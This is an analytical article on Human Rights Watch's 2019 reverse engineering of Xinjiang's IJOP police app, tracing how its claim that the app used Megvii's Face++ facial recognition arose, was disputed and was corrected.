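# The Face++ code in Xinjiang's IJOP police app: what Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 and what it corrected

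## The police app, Face++ and how the app was examined

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a computer system that police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, use to gather data on residents and pick out people for investigation. Police and other officials use an Android app to send data to the system and receive instructions from it. Most of what outsiders know about the app comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). In the first version, published in early May 2019, Human Rights Watch wrote that the app used facial recognition from Face++, a brand of the Beijing company Megvii. It corrected that statement in June. Both the original statement and the correction are based on a reading of the app's code by people who could not log in to the app.

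### The system and its builders

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. Since late 2016 the authorities have detained people there on a mass scale under a "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism", and Human Rights Watch cited estimates of up to one million people in "political education" camps. The IJOP serves that campaign by flagging people to officials, and some of those people end up in the camps.

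According to government procurement documents, the IJOP receives data from surveillance cameras, some of which have facial recognition, and from "wifi sniffers", which record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also receives data from police checkpoints and the visitor registers of schools and housing compounds. The IJOP warns some checkpoints in real time about whom to stop. The wider system therefore included facial recognition regardless of what the phone app contained, and a finding about Face++ code in the app does not establish anything about the cameras.

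Much of the system's logic looks crude. For example, if the person buying petrol for a car is not its registered owner, an officer is told to find out why. Human Rights Watch examined only the app, so it could not establish how far the central system went beyond if-then rules like this one.

The contractor behind the IJOP is China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned military contractor. In March 2016 CETC announced it had won a government contract for a program to collate data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism. In procurement notices, the IJOP's supplier is the Xinjiang Lianhai Cangzhi Company, a wholly owned CETC subsidiary.

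There is good evidence that a different company, Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering Company (HBFEC), wrote the phone app. The app carries an HBFEC copyright line for 2014 to 2016, and its internal package name begins with "com.hbfec". Its digital certificate, which lets a phone check who issued a piece of software, matches that of another app that HBFEC had officially released. CETC founded HBFEC and owned all of it until 2017, when it sold the company to GCI Science & Technology while keeping a stake of nearly 40 per cent through two research institutes.

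In February 2019 Human Rights Watch sent seven questions to the chairmen of CETC and HBFEC, and it had received no answer by the time it published. None of the questions concerned facial recognition or other firms' software inside the app. That is a pity, because HBFEC is best placed to explain why its programmers included any given component.

### What officials do with the app

The first of the app's three main functions is collecting personal data. An official chooses the setting from a menu (such as a home visit, the street or a political education camp) and fills in a form with details including the person's height, blood type and political affiliation. In some settings, another menu lists 36 "person types" to which the authorities pay special attention. These include unofficial imams, people who have returned from abroad, and anyone who collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm",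 has more children than the family planning rules allow, or knows both welding and how to make explosives. Another type is people who do not socialise with their neighbours and seldom use the front door.

An officer who finds a person, vehicle, object or event suspicious files a report by writing a description, adding the location and an identifying number such as a licence plate, and attaching photographs or audio.

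In the third function, "investigative missions", the central system sends an officer to look into someone. For unusual electricity use, the officer receives the dates and a meter reading, visits the household, and picks a reason from a menu that includes "renovation", new domestic appliances and "no explanation". The officer then decides whether the police should investigate in depth. Other missions include checking for 51 network tools, among them WhatsApp, Telegram, Skype and more than a dozen virtual private networks (VPNs), which let users get round China's internet controls. For people whom the system has "matched" at a checkpoint, the code contains three possible instructions: collect information, keep the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

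In this last kind of mission, the system can match a person by identity card, by their phone's identifying numbers, or by facial recognition. A related screen, the "embassy alert", shows how closely the photograph on a person's identity card resembles another photograph of them.

### Face++ as a product for developers

HBFEC used a component from Baidu, the Chinese internet company, for the app's maps and route planning. Outside developers can build Face++ into their own software in much the same way. The corrected text of Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes Face++ as a major Chinese facial recognition company that promotes its products for public security uses, though Megvii is the company and Face++ is its platform.

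They can do so in two ways, both of which Face++ still offered in April 2024, according to its product page *Face Detection*. One is a web interface (API), through which the app sends a photograph to Face++'s servers. The servers analyse it and send back a result, such as the position of a face. The other is a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that the developer puts inside the app so that the phone can analyse the photograph itself, even offline.

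The web route requires an account. Sutherland explains in *FacePlusPlus*, a manual for users of another company's software, that each application a developer registers gets a key and a matching secret, and that every request must include both. The service refuses requests without a valid pair, and the hobby programmer sohobloo warns of this "authorization error" in *SmilingRex*. Sutherland adds that credentials from the old Face++ do not work in its successor, Face++ Cognitive Services. Face++ code can therefore remain in an app after its key has stopped working, though nothing shows that this happened to HBFEC.

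Based on Face++'s price page in April 2019, Human Rights Watch wrote that companies using Face++ in an app have to purchase a licence. That may well be true of the SDK in a finished product, but the terms Face++ has published at other times don't require a purchased licence for every use. Face++'s *Price Model* lists a free plan that needs no credit card, alongside pay-as-you-go, prepaid and licensed use. Face++'s *Free Policy* gives each account one free key for the web interface and allows a short trial of the SDK, with a licence that lasts a day; developers have to contact the sales staff for the offline version. Neither page is dated, so the terms may have been different in 2017, when HBFEC issued the version of the app that Human Rights Watch examined.

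If they were similar, a programmer at HBFEC could have opened an account, pasted in a key and tried the service without anyone at Megvii making a decision about it. Face++ code in an app is good evidence that the app's developer was interested in Face++, but it is much weaker evidence of a contract, and it cannot show that Megvii knew where the app would be used. Web requests pass through Face++'s servers, where the company can log each one against an account, whereas an SDK that analyses faces offline need not send the company any record of each use.

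### Taking the app apart

Human Rights Watch obtained the app in early 2018 and studied it until February 2019. It reverse engineered the app, taking the finished software apart to learn how it worked without its developers' help. An Android app is installed from a single file, an APK, whose contents are meant for machines. A decompiler turns much of that file back into something close to the programmers' source code, with most of the names of screens, database columns and menu entries intact. The researchers learned a great deal from those names. They examined only version 2.1.2.7762, published on 20 November 2017.

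Human Rights Watch staff disassembled the app first. The organisation then brought in Cure53, a Berlin security firm, with money from the Open Technology Fund, a US-funded body that supports work against online censorship and surveillance. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) records ten days of work in late November 2018, not counting preparation and writing.

*Chinese Police & CloudPets* (Aranguren, 2019), a conference talk by a former team lead at the firm, gives the clearest account of the preparations. The testers unpacked the APK, ran its Chinese text through Google Translate, and rebuilt the app in what Aranguren calls broken English. They routed its internet traffic through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, so they could inspect the traffic without revealing themselves to whoever ran the servers.

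The remaining obstacle was the log-in, which required an account with the Chinese police that nobody on the project had. Each screen of an Android app is a separate unit called an "activity", and a developer can mark an activity so that it can be opened from outside the app. The testers rebuilt the app with every activity marked this way and wrote a command to open each screen. Human Rights Watch's researchers could then use these commands to open the screens that normally appear only after log-in.

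Cure53 also searched the code behind each screen of interest for the data the app would send. This often turned up more data than the screen displayed. The form about people who had stayed abroad too long, for instance, also transmits the officer's identity and location.

Cure53 wrote up 24 findings and graded each one:

| Grade | Meaning | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | The code and the screen clearly indicate a human rights violation | 3 |
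| Evident | The code strongly suggests a violation | 1 |
| Assumed | There are signs of a violation, but the wider context is unknown | 15 |
| Unclear | The initial suspicion was not confirmed | 5 |

In its introduction, Cure53 refers to four proven cases, apparently including the one graded "Evident". The grades combine a technical question (does the app do this?) with a legal one (does that violate human rights?). Cure53 used the European Convention on Human Rights as its baseline and left the final legal judgement to others. "Proven" does not mean that Cure53 saw police use a feature. The firm graded the list of network tools "Evident", but noted that the code does not show what happens to an officer's report once it reaches headquarters. The "Unclear" findings include code for looking up book titles, which no other part of the app seemed to use.

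Human Rights Watch disclosed that it had no username or password for the app and did not connect to the IJOP's servers to fetch data. This was the main limit on its examination, because many screens display what the server sends. Without that data, some came up blank and others crashed. The researchers recreated some pages faithfully but had to infer the rest from the code, including the page with the 36 person types. In the one outside check, a person who knew the app from Xinjiang looked at the screenshots and recognised it.

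The researchers could not watch the app in use. They saw no real alerts or names, only the programmers' mock examples, and could not tell which features officials used daily and which had never worked. This limit matters more for Face++ than for most of the app, because its code turned out to belong to the log-in, the one step that nobody on the project could complete.

### What Cure53 wrote about faces

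The terms "Face++", "Megvii" and "facial recognition" do not appear in the text of Cure53's 51-page report. Three passages cover related subjects.

Human Rights Watch had asked Cure53 what the app's "warn activities" were. Cure53 used as its example a screen internally named "FaceWarning", on which an officer can confirm an identity check. It concluded that headquarters pushes such warnings to the officer, but did not discuss how the faces were compared.

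Another passage lists the data fields behind a screen about a person under investigation, including a photograph taken on the spot, the photograph from the identity card, and a value called "similarity". According to Cure53, the app retrieves these details from the server. Another computer had probably already compared the two photographs, and the phone only displayed the score. If so, the app could show an officer facial recognition results without having its own facial recognition software. Cure53 did not test this, and the passage does not rule out that other parts of the app compared faces on the phone.

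The last passage quotes from the log-in code to answer a question about how officers communicate with headquarters. The quoted lines handle a username, a password and the address of a messaging server. They do not mention Face++, but they are only an excerpt chosen for a different purpose.

The absence means little, because each of the 24 findings answers a question or suggestion from Human Rights Watch, and none of those was about facial recognition or which companies' components the app contained. Cure53 also had just ten days, and it was looking for human rights violations. Still, its report does not support any statement about Face++ in either the first or the corrected version of Human Rights Watch's report. Human Rights Watch most likely found the name when it read the code itself, which it had begun doing before Cure53 started and could continue afterwards with the rebuilt copy of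 the app.

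## May 2019: the first finding and Megvii's denial

Human Rights Watch (2019) announced its study of the app in a news release dated 1 May 2019, and the first press stories appeared the same day. Its later correction gives the publication date as 2 May. In the 68-page PDF, Face++ takes up only two sentences in a list of the app's lesser functions, a footnote about licences, and one word in a heading, but these put Megvii in the headlines.

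### What the first version said

On page 21, Human Rights Watch wrote that the app "uses a facial recognition functionality by Face++", which it called a well-known facial recognition company in China. It said the function was for checking whether the photograph on an identity card matches the person's face, or for comparing the pictures on two documents. A reader would likely take this to mean that the tool worked and that officers pointed it at people.

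Human Rights Watch was more careful about other items in the same list. It wrote that the app "appears to" collect data about nearby wireless networks, suggested several possible purposes, and said it was unclear how the data was used. It cited the app's source code for its statement about Baidu's maps. The Face++ item has no qualification and no stated source. Elsewhere in the PDF, Human Rights Watch supports its reading of the code with the programmers' own names for screens, such as "PassportWarnActivity". It gave no screen, name or line of code for Face++, so outsiders could not check the claim or tell which part of the app it concerned.

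The first version does not connect the claim on page 21 to the "embassy alert" on page 36, a screen that shows how closely two photographs match. Readers looking for the function would probably have settled on that screen, but Human Rights Watch does not mention Face++ when describing it.

### The licence and the recommendations

In the footnote to the Face++ item, Human Rights Watch states that companies using Face++ in an app have to purchase a licence, and links to the SDK section of Face++'s price page. Together with the main text's claim that the police app uses Face++, this implies that somebody paid Megvii for a licence. Human Rights Watch did not state that conclusion, but the footnote has no other obvious purpose.

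The argument is weak even if the app did use Face++, because Megvii has also offered free keys and short trials. Human Rights Watch read the price page almost 17 months after HBFEC issued the version of the app that it examined. A paid licence also would not show that Megvii had agreed to work on a police system, since a customer could buy the licence for another product and reuse the code.

Face++ appears again on page 56, in the heading of the recommendations to companies operating in Xinjiang, "including CETC, HBFEC, Baidu, Face++, and Hikvision". The heading lists Face++ with the IJOP's contractor, the app's developer, and Hikvision, a CETC subsidiary that had won a contract in 2017 to supply equipment to the IJOP. Human Rights Watch cited no such contract or project for Face++. The only evidence in the PDF that Face++ operated in Xinjiang was the code in the app.

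Being on the list could have had serious consequences, because on page 55 Human Rights Watch urged governments to add "CETC and others named in this report" to their export control lists, which restrict a company's access to foreign technology. According to one of the report's footnotes, the United States had already listed CETC and HBFEC in August 2018, so in the United States the recommendation mattered mainly for the other Chinese companies in the report, including Face++.

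### What Megvii denied

Megvii gave its fullest reply to the news agency Bloomberg. In an early copy of that story, which Press Herald published, the company made these points:

- It had no relationship with the IJOP database.
- It did not know why its technology had appeared in the police app.
- It did not host any third party's data.
- It had no access to the IJOP platform or to the national identity card database.
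- Human Rights Watch had not given it access to the full report before publication.

Megvii also told ABC News that it had "no understanding of why Face++ technology may be found" in the app. ABC's page no longer includes that quotation, but Biometric Update's *Megvii accused of providing facial biometrics for repressive Chinese surveillance system* does.

In these statements, Megvii did not deny that the code was in the app, or that it worked. Its points about data and access answered accusations that Human Rights Watch had not made. An SDK working offline would give Megvii neither data nor access, but the police could still use it to match faces. Even if the app had used the web service, Face++'s servers could have analysed a photograph and returned a result without keeping the photograph, and Megvii might not have called that hosting.

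So Megvii's reply and the claim on page 21 could both have been true. The reply contradicted only what readers were likely to infer from the footnote and the heading, that Megvii had a business connection with the IJOP. Megvii's claim of ignorance was also plausible, since a developer could sign up for Face++ without speaking to anyone at the company.

Megvii denied a connection with one system in Xinjiang, but some summaries made the denial broader. FindBiometrics reported that Megvii had no knowledge of police use of its technology. That cannot be right as a general statement, because Megvii's technology had helped China's Ministry of Public Security make more than 5,000 arrests of fugitives since 2016, according to South China Morning Post's *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war*.

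The newspaper, which belongs to the Megvii investor Alibaba, interviewed Megvii's chief executive, Yin Qi, about two weeks after the report came out. Yin would say only that somebody ought to be held responsible for Xinjiang and that technology was "definitely not to blame". Megvii added that it did not design its products to target or label ethnic groups, and that it required clients not to use them for illegal purposes, including infringing human rights. Megvii could enforce that requirement only if it knew what its clients were doing, and it had just said it did not know how its code had reached a police app.

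### Whether Human Rights Watch asked Megvii first

The first version prints only one letter, which asked CETC and HBFEC for a reply by 4 March. The methodology section does not mention any attempt to contact Megvii. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), a web page about a leaked list of detainees, mentions a separate appendix to the report, so there may have been other correspondence.

The earliest known contact between Megvii and Human Rights Watch is an email from Megvii on 1 May, the date of the news release. Human Rights Watch (2019) cites the email in a footnote to the corrected PDF but does not say whether Megvii was answering a question or writing on its own initiative after journalists had called. Megvii complained that it had not seen the "full report", so it may have seen part of it. Still, Human Rights Watch most likely did not ask Megvii for comment before it finished the PDF.

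Human Rights Watch left a gap in its research by not asking Megvii about the account. It could not log in to the app and watch the Face++ code run, but Megvii could check its own records to see whether anyone had used the account. Asking would have taken little effort, though Human Rights Watch would have needed to check the answer because Megvii had an obvious interest in the result.

In its later correction, Human Rights Watch wrote that its report had included Megvii's denial of any relationship with the IJOP. The original PDF does not contain that denial or mention Megvii by name. Neither of its passages about Face++ includes a reply, although the methodology section records that CETC and HBFEC had not responded. Human Rights Watch may have added the denial to the web edition after the PDF was finished.

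### The reported licence with CETC

In the early Bloomberg story, Megvii also said it had a contract with CETC for a Face++ licence, for e-government services such as paying bills or unlocking a mobile device. Macau Daily Times printed the same sentence, and Biometric Update repeated the information and credited Bloomberg. All three accounts go back to a single news report.

The sentence is missing from a later version of the story on Bloomberg's partner site BloombergQuint. The two versions differ as follows:

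| Subject | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Face matching in the app | Uses technology from a firm that Alibaba backs | Uses facial recognition technology; no firm named |
| Face++ | The app uses it | Human Rights Watch found its code, then corrected the report |
| Licences | Megvii has a contract with CETC for a Face++ licence for e-government services | Megvii has granted no licence related to the IJOP app |
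| Relationship with the IJOP | Megvii says it has none | Same |

Bloomberg probably made the changes in the first days of June. The later version mentions Human Rights Watch's correction of that month, and TechCentral's *Report shows sophistication of China mass surveillance* (2019) carried the new opening on 6 June. The later version gives no reason for dropping the mention of a contract with CETC, and Bloomberg's separate story about the correction, *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police*, does not mention such a contract.

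The later statement about licences does not retract the earlier one, since Megvii could have licensed Face++ to CETC for paying bills without licensing it for the police app. Oddly for a news story, the later sentence states as fact, without attribution, something Bloomberg could hardly have known except from Megvii. The company probably supplied the sentence and may have asked for the change. It is unclear whether the original sentence was wrong or Megvii merely disliked it. Bloomberg had paraphrased Megvii's reply, so its reporters could have misunderstood it. On the other hand, companies seldom volunteer a connection with a military contractor on the day they are trying to distance themselves from it.

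If the contract existed, Megvii had a commercial relationship with the company that built the IJOP, even though the licence was for something else. The contract would also offer a simple explanation for the code, because CETC wholly owned HBFEC until 2017 and HBFEC's programmers could have used the group's licence or copied a component from another CETC product. Human Rights Watch later reported that the Face++ code was in the app's log-in function, and logging in with a face is similar to unlocking a device with one.

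This remains a guess. According to Bloomberg, CETC had 169,000 employees, and a contract with one part of a group that size may have had nothing to do with HBFEC. None of the news stories says when the contract was signed, which part of CETC signed it, or which products it covered. If CETC signed it after November 2017, the contract cannot explain code in a version of the app that HBFEC issued that month.

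### The first press coverage and the investors

Journalists quickly turned a statement about what the app used into one about what Megvii had supplied. Biometric Update wrote that Human Rights Watch had identified Face++ as a "supplier" of facial recognition for the app, and the South China Morning Post described the finding the same way. Human Rights Watch had not used that word for Face++, though its footnote and heading made that reading easy. Bloomberg mentioned the face matching in its second sentence, along with Alibaba's stake in the firm behind it. *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens* (Ordonez and Jung, 2019), published by ABC News on 1 May, also reported that the app used Megvii's technology. The story now carries a note, dated 6 June, explaining that Human Rights Watch has corrected the claim.

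The story came at a bad time for Megvii. In January, Bloomberg had reported that the company was considering listing its shares in Hong Kong to raise up to $1 billion. On 30 April, the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, had urged American companies to think twice about doing business in Xinjiang. Biometric Update was already discussing sanctions and judged that extending them to Megvii would be a significant escalation.

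Bloomberg asked four of Megvii's investors for comment. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant Financial declined, and Sinovation Ventures and Foxconn did not respond. According to FinanceAsia's *Megvii's IPO raises question*, investors grew nervous when the report came out. Megvii's executives quickly held a conference call to reassure them and promised to find out what was behind the story, the article says.

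Megvii announced a new funding round just after the report appeared. FindBiometrics put the company's value at a little over $4 billion and reported that Bank of China Group Investment had contributed $200 million. The investors had probably agreed the terms before they heard about the police app, so the round is poor evidence that they were unconcerned.

About a week after Yin's interview, the press reported that the US government was considering cutting off Chinese video surveillance companies, including Megvii, from American technology. The South China Morning Post attributed the proposal to concerns over human rights violations and did not report that the Face++ finding had prompted it.

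## May and June 2019: the corrections and the evidence that the code was inactive

On 27 May, 26 days after its first email, Megvii contacted Human Rights Watch again through its public relations firm, Brunswick Group. According to Human Rights Watch, the company said it had analysed its access logs and found that nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the app's code. Eight days later Human Rights Watch wrote that the Face++ code belongs to the app's log-in function and is inoperable, and that wording still stands.

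### The interim notice and the final text

Before that, Human Rights Watch had posted a shorter notice at the end of the online report. The South China Morning Post quoted the notice in its profile of Megvii's chief executive. In it, Human Rights Watch conceded that the original text "did not precisely convey our analysis at that time" and said that the Face++ code might have been left in the app without being deployed. The organisation had reached "no conclusion" for the moment about Face++'s relationship to the IJOP and promised to keep investigating.

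The exact date of this notice is unknown. The newspaper's story mentions press reports, published about three weeks after the Human Rights Watch report, that Washington might cut Megvii off from American technology. The story does not mention the final correction. The notice also describes Face++ as a publicly accessible platform, which Human Rights Watch elsewhere credits to Megvii's emails of 1 and 27 May. The notice most likely went up between 27 May and 3 June, though Human Rights Watch could have written it earlier in response to the first email.

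The date of the final correction is more certain. Dai reported in *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang* that it came out on a Tuesday, which was 4 June, and Ordonez and Jung's ABC News story carries an update about it dated 6 June. Human Rights Watch's *Corrections* page reproduces the final notice but not the interim one.

The interim notice comes closest to explaining the mistake. If the text did not convey the analysis, as Human Rights Watch admitted there, then the analysts had found something narrower than what it printed. My best guess is that the error happened in the writing, when somebody who knew that the app contained Face++ code and that some screens compared photographs connected the two. Unfortunately, Human Rights Watch dropped the admission from the final notice and did not say there how the error happened.

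The first and final versions differ as follows:

| Subject | First version, early May | Final correction, 4 June |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | The app "uses a facial recognition functionality by Face++" | The app "contains code for facial recognition at log-in from Face++", which is inoperable |
| Matching a face to an identity card, or two photographs to each other | Face++ does this | The app can do this; no supplier given |
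| Megvii's relationship with the IJOP | Not discussed in the PDF, though Human Rights Watch later wrote that its report had included Megvii's denial | The company states that it has none |
| Footnote 57 | Companies that use Face++ in an app must buy a licence | Megvii's own statements about its police customers |
| Heading of the recommendations to companies | CETC, HBFEC, Baidu, Face++ and Hikvision | CETC, HBFEC, Baidu and Hikvision |

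Human Rights Watch's correction that the Face++ code was part of the log-in function matters at least as much as its statement that the code was "inoperable", which got most of the attention. A face check at log-in identifies the officer holding the phone, but the first version of the report said Face++ checked residents' faces. That original claim would still be unsupported even if Human Rights Watch were wrong about the code being inoperable. Megvii's logs don't show where the code is in the app, and the only source for that is Human Rights Watch's reading of the code.

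### Megvii's access logs

Megvii is the only source for what the logs show. Human Rights Watch paraphrased the company's emails and did not say that it had seen any log entries. Dai and Bloomberg both attributed to Human Rights Watch the statement that the code was never actively used, but in the correction it is Megvii's claim about its own records.

To search its logs, Megvii had to know which account to look for. Human Rights Watch may have passed on the account details from the code. Bloomberg reported that the app had been publicly available online in 2018, so Megvii could also have found the details itself.

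The logs' value as evidence depends on which Face++ product HBFEC's programmers had used. Every use of the web interface sends a request that Megvii can count, so if an account has no requests, nobody used it. The development kit (SDK) can work offline on the phone, in which case the log would be empty whether or not police used it.

The evidence is mixed on whether the code was for Face++'s SDK or its web interface. In the first version, Human Rights Watch (2019) linked to the SDK section of Face++'s price page, which suggests that its researchers thought they had found the SDK. The later texts fit the web interface better. The interim notice describes code that "connects to a publicly accessible platform", and in footnote 58 of the corrected PDF, Human Rights Watch reports Megvii's explanation that the account information in the app was not actively connecting to its servers. Megvii would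 be unlikely to offer its server logs as evidence if the product never contacted a server, unless it was being careless or misleading. I think the web interface is much more likely, but Human Rights Watch has not published the few lines of code that would settle the question.

The wording leaves two smaller points unclear. Human Rights Watch gives Megvii's claim as "never actively used" in the correction, which covers the whole life of the account, but as "not actively connecting" in the footnote, which could describe only the account's state when Megvii looked. It is also unclear what "actively" excludes. A programmer in Hebei who tried the service a few times would have left some requests in the log, and Megvii might reasonably not count those as active use. It is also not known how far back the logs went, and HBFEC had issued this version of the app 18 months earlier.

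Megvii should also have been able to see when the account was opened and with what contact details, but it has not made either public. It still told Bloomberg in June that it did not know why its code was in the police app, and FinanceAsia later wrote that how the code got there "remains a mystery". If HBFEC or another part of CETC registered the account, that would largely explain it, particularly as Megvii had reportedly spoken in May of a licence contract with CETC. Megvii may have an innocent reason for not publishing the details, such as the privacy of account holders or a registration under a throwaway address. Still, when it released the records that helped it, it chose to leave out those that would have explained the code.

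### Human Rights Watch's reading of the code

Human Rights Watch wrote that it had "confirmed independently" that the code was inoperable. In footnote 58, it added that later analysis showed the Face++ function had no connection to the screens that police would use. I would count these findings as one piece of evidence, because the second is probably the reason for the first: police could not use code that no screen could reach.

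A researcher doesn't need a police account to check whether the app runs the Face++ code. The usual method is to trace the calls from each screen. Each button or event on a screen runs some code, which runs other code, and a program can map all the paths. If no path leads to the Face++ code, the app will not normally run it. Human Rights Watch could also check whether the log-in screen, which appears before anyone types a password, offered a face scan.

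An analyst could mistakenly conclude that the code was inactive. Android programs can call code by a name they assemble while running, which a simple search will miss. A server can also switch on a hidden feature. And a face log-in often becomes available only after a user has signed in with a password and registered a face, so its absence from the opening screen would not prove that the code was inactive. All of these would normally leave traces elsewhere in the code, such as a screen for registering the officer's face, and a competent analyst looking for those traces would probably find them.

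Human Rights Watch did not describe its method, so it is impossible to say whether it looked for them. It also did not say who did the work. The corrected PDF credits the organisation's information security director, Seamus Tuohy, with guiding the reverse engineering as a whole, and Bloomberg reported that Human Rights Watch relied on its own examination. Nothing indicates that Cure53 took part in the second examination. "Inoperable" could mean that nothing calls the code, that the account key no longer works, or that a necessary file is missing. The footnote suggests the first.

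The phrase "that police would use" does not rule out a screen that police would not use, such as a test page that a programmer built to try out the service and never removed. That would explain how a real Face++ account could exist alongside a function that no officer could reach.

Despite these gaps, I think the finding is credible, mainly because of who made it. Human Rights Watch had published the opposite claim, journalists had repeated it around the world, and the organisation had good reason to defend it if the code supported it. Its analysts had worked with the app for over a year and had a rebuilt copy in which they could open the screens directly. They could have said that they had reached no conclusion, but they told readers that the code did not work.

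The finding is also consistent with Megvii's logs but doesn't depend on them. The finding concerns the inside of the app, the logs concern traffic at Megvii's end, and the two come from parties with opposing interests. If the code used the web interface, either piece of evidence would lead us to expect the other.

### Unused code and the book-search example

In footnote 58, Human Rights Watch agreed with Megvii that developers often leave non-functional code in an app. Developers do this for ordinary reasons. They add ready-made components whole, even when they need only a small part. They also try out a feature, drop it, and leave the files in place because removing them might break something. Android's build tools can strip out unused code, but the developer has to turn this on.

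HBFEC probably had not used a tool to remove unused code from the app. ProGuard, the standard tool for this at the time, also replaces the names programmers give to parts of the code with meaningless letters by default, but the excerpts in Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP” 12.2018* (2018) are full of readable names such as "WifiHelper" and "getScanResult". Unused code is to be expected in an app built without such a tool.

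Cure53 documented one of them. Human Rights Watch staff had found a file whose name referred to searching the contents of books. They suspected that police might use the app to scan a book, look up its ISBN (the number that identifies an edition) through Google, and perhaps compare it with a list of banned titles. This was plausible in Xinjiang. Cure53 searched the decompiled code and found no code that used the file's contents.

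The file's location suggests how it got there. HBFEC's own code is in folders that begin with "com/fec", but the book-search file is in "com/turui/bank/ocr", which looks like another developer's component for reading bank cards with the phone's camera. The text inside the file refers to ZXing, a free barcode-reading library whose sample app could look up a book from the barcode on its cover. Most likely, the maker of the card reader copied code from ZXing, including the book search, and HBFEC then used the card reader, possibly without knowing that the book search was in it.

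The lines that Cure53 quotes are only fixed labels, which Java's compiler normally copies into whatever code uses them. A search for the file's name can therefore find nothing even when the feature works. An analyst has to search for the labels as well, and Cure53 does not say whether it did. Its conclusion that the code was "not in use" is still very likely right, given where the file came from.

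The example shows that finding code in this app is poor evidence that police use that code. Human Rights Watch handled the book search well. It asked Cure53 about the feature, got a negative answer, and did not list a book scanner among the app's functions. It did not ask the same question about Face++.

Cure53's report also describes a component that does work, Baidu's location software. The routine that sends an officer's location and the nearby wireless networks receives the location in a format from that software. A reader can follow the data from Baidu's component to the message that leaves the phone. Human Rights Watch has not published a similar account of the Face++ code, either to support its first claim or to show where the connection is missing.

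The comparison with the book search is limited because someone had to sign up for a Face++ account, whereas a label about books can arrive unnoticed in someone else's component. That person may have worked for HBFEC or for the maker of a component that HBFEC reused. Either way, someone at some point meant to use Face++ for something, so stray code only partly explains its presence in the app.

A later dispute in Hong Kong involved similar evidence. According to Mobile ID World's *After Code Exposé, Hong Kong Officials Insist COVID App Was Not Meant*, the news agency FactWire found face detection capabilities in the government's contact-tracing app, and officials played down the discovery. The code's presence alone could not show whether the officials were right.

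### Other versions of the app

The final correction covers only the version of the app that Human Rights Watch examined, in which Face++ "seems not to have collaborated". HBFEC published that version on 20 November 2017, when officials had already been using the app for some time. Human Rights Watch's footnotes cite a notice about a training session on the IJOP app in Karakax County in February 2017, and a source from April 2018 on the app's use. The version number, 2.1.2.7762, also implies many earlier builds.

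Examining one version of the app cannot rule out that face log-in worked in an earlier version and HBFEC then disconnected it, or that the programmers were halfway through building it and finished it in 2018. Megvii's logs, if complete, would be better evidence on this, because they would record requests from any version that used the same account, up to the day in May 2019 when Megvii checked. They would not show the use of a version with a different account or an offline kit. I know of no evidence that such a version existed. An abandoned trial seems the most likely explanation, but I base that more on how programmers usually work than on evidence from the app.

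### Face matching without a named supplier

Human Rights Watch removed Face++'s name from its description of the app's face-matching function. The corrected text still describes the app as checking whether a face matches the photograph on an identity card, or whether the photographs on two documents match, but does not name the technology's supplier.

Cure53's excerpts suggest that a server does the matching and the phone only displays the score. If so, reverse engineering the app could not reveal the supplier's name.

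One candidate is CETC, which makes checkpoint machines called "three-dimensional portrait and integrated data doors". One of them stood at the entrance to the Aq Mosque in Urumqi in 2018. Human Rights Watch says that some checkpoints with these machines recognise people by face or identity card and also collect identifiers from their phones. It also says that the IJOP alerts officers to people it has matched at checkpoints. But a company that makes such machines may buy the face recognition from another company.

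Megvii also remains possible, but only in the sense that many companies do. Abacus' *Why one of China's largest facial recognition companies faces a US ban* (2019) quotes a man, apparently speaking for Megvii, who says that the company sells customers a server loaded with Face++ and has no access to the data. If police had such a server, it would add no Face++ code to an officer's phone and need not leave any entry in Megvii's access logs, so the evidence in the correction would look the same. There is no sign that the IJOP used one. The possibility is a reason not to read too much into the correction, but it does not support the original accusation.

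### What Human Rights Watch added about Megvii

Human Rights Watch softened its claim about the app but hardened its description of Face++, which it had first described only as well known. The corrected text describes it as a major company that promotes its facial recognition products "for public security uses".

In the new footnote 57, Human Rights Watch supports this with Megvii's own publicity, in which the company says that it "services the Ministry of Public Security" and that its Urban Eyes Intelligent Security System is "used in 32 provincial and municipal police bureaus". Human Rights Watch read these pages on 29 May, two days after the message about the logs, so it was already looking for stronger evidence. The new footnote replaced the one about licences, but Human Rights Watch did not mention this change in its correction notice.

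The quotations are good evidence that Megvii sold to Chinese police, since a company has little reason to invent such customers on its own website. They do not show that it did so in Xinjiang. The 32 bureaus include both provincial and municipal forces, so the number does not show which provinces they cover.

Human Rights Watch said it would no longer "highlight" Face++ in the recommendations because the company seemed not to have collaborated on the app. It added that the recommendations were still "pertinent to any company providing public security technology operating in Xinjiang". That principle is reasonable, but the corrected report contains no evidence that Megvii was such a company.

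The new standard is also hard to reconcile with keeping Baidu in the heading. Baidu's software does work in the app, but Human Rights Watch offers no evidence that Baidu collaborated with HBFEC, whose programmers could have added the maps on their own. By a test of collaboration, Human Rights Watch should have removed Baidu along with Face++, unless working code is enough, in which case it gave the wrong reason for removing Face++.

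Human Rights Watch also did not change its advice that governments add "CETC and others named in this report" to their export control lists. The corrected report still names Face++, in the description of the app and in the correction itself, so the advice literally still covers it, though Human Rights Watch very likely did not intend that.

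## Since June 2019: how the finding and its correction have been used

In the correction, Human Rights Watch wrote that Face++ "seems not to have collaborated" in the version of the IJOP app it had examined. Most journalists who reported this did not mention that the statement covered only that version. Four months later the US government put Megvii on an export blacklist for other reasons, and Megvii cited the correction in its defence.

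### How the press reported the correction

Dai quoted the words "seems not to have collaborated" but ended the sentence with "in the development of that app", which covers every version. In the headline, Human Rights Watch declares Megvii "not behind" the app. According to BuzzFeed News' *Here’s How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*, the first version came out in December 2016, eleven months before the one Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered. Human Rights Watch had not checked the earlier versions, though the headline may well be true of them too.

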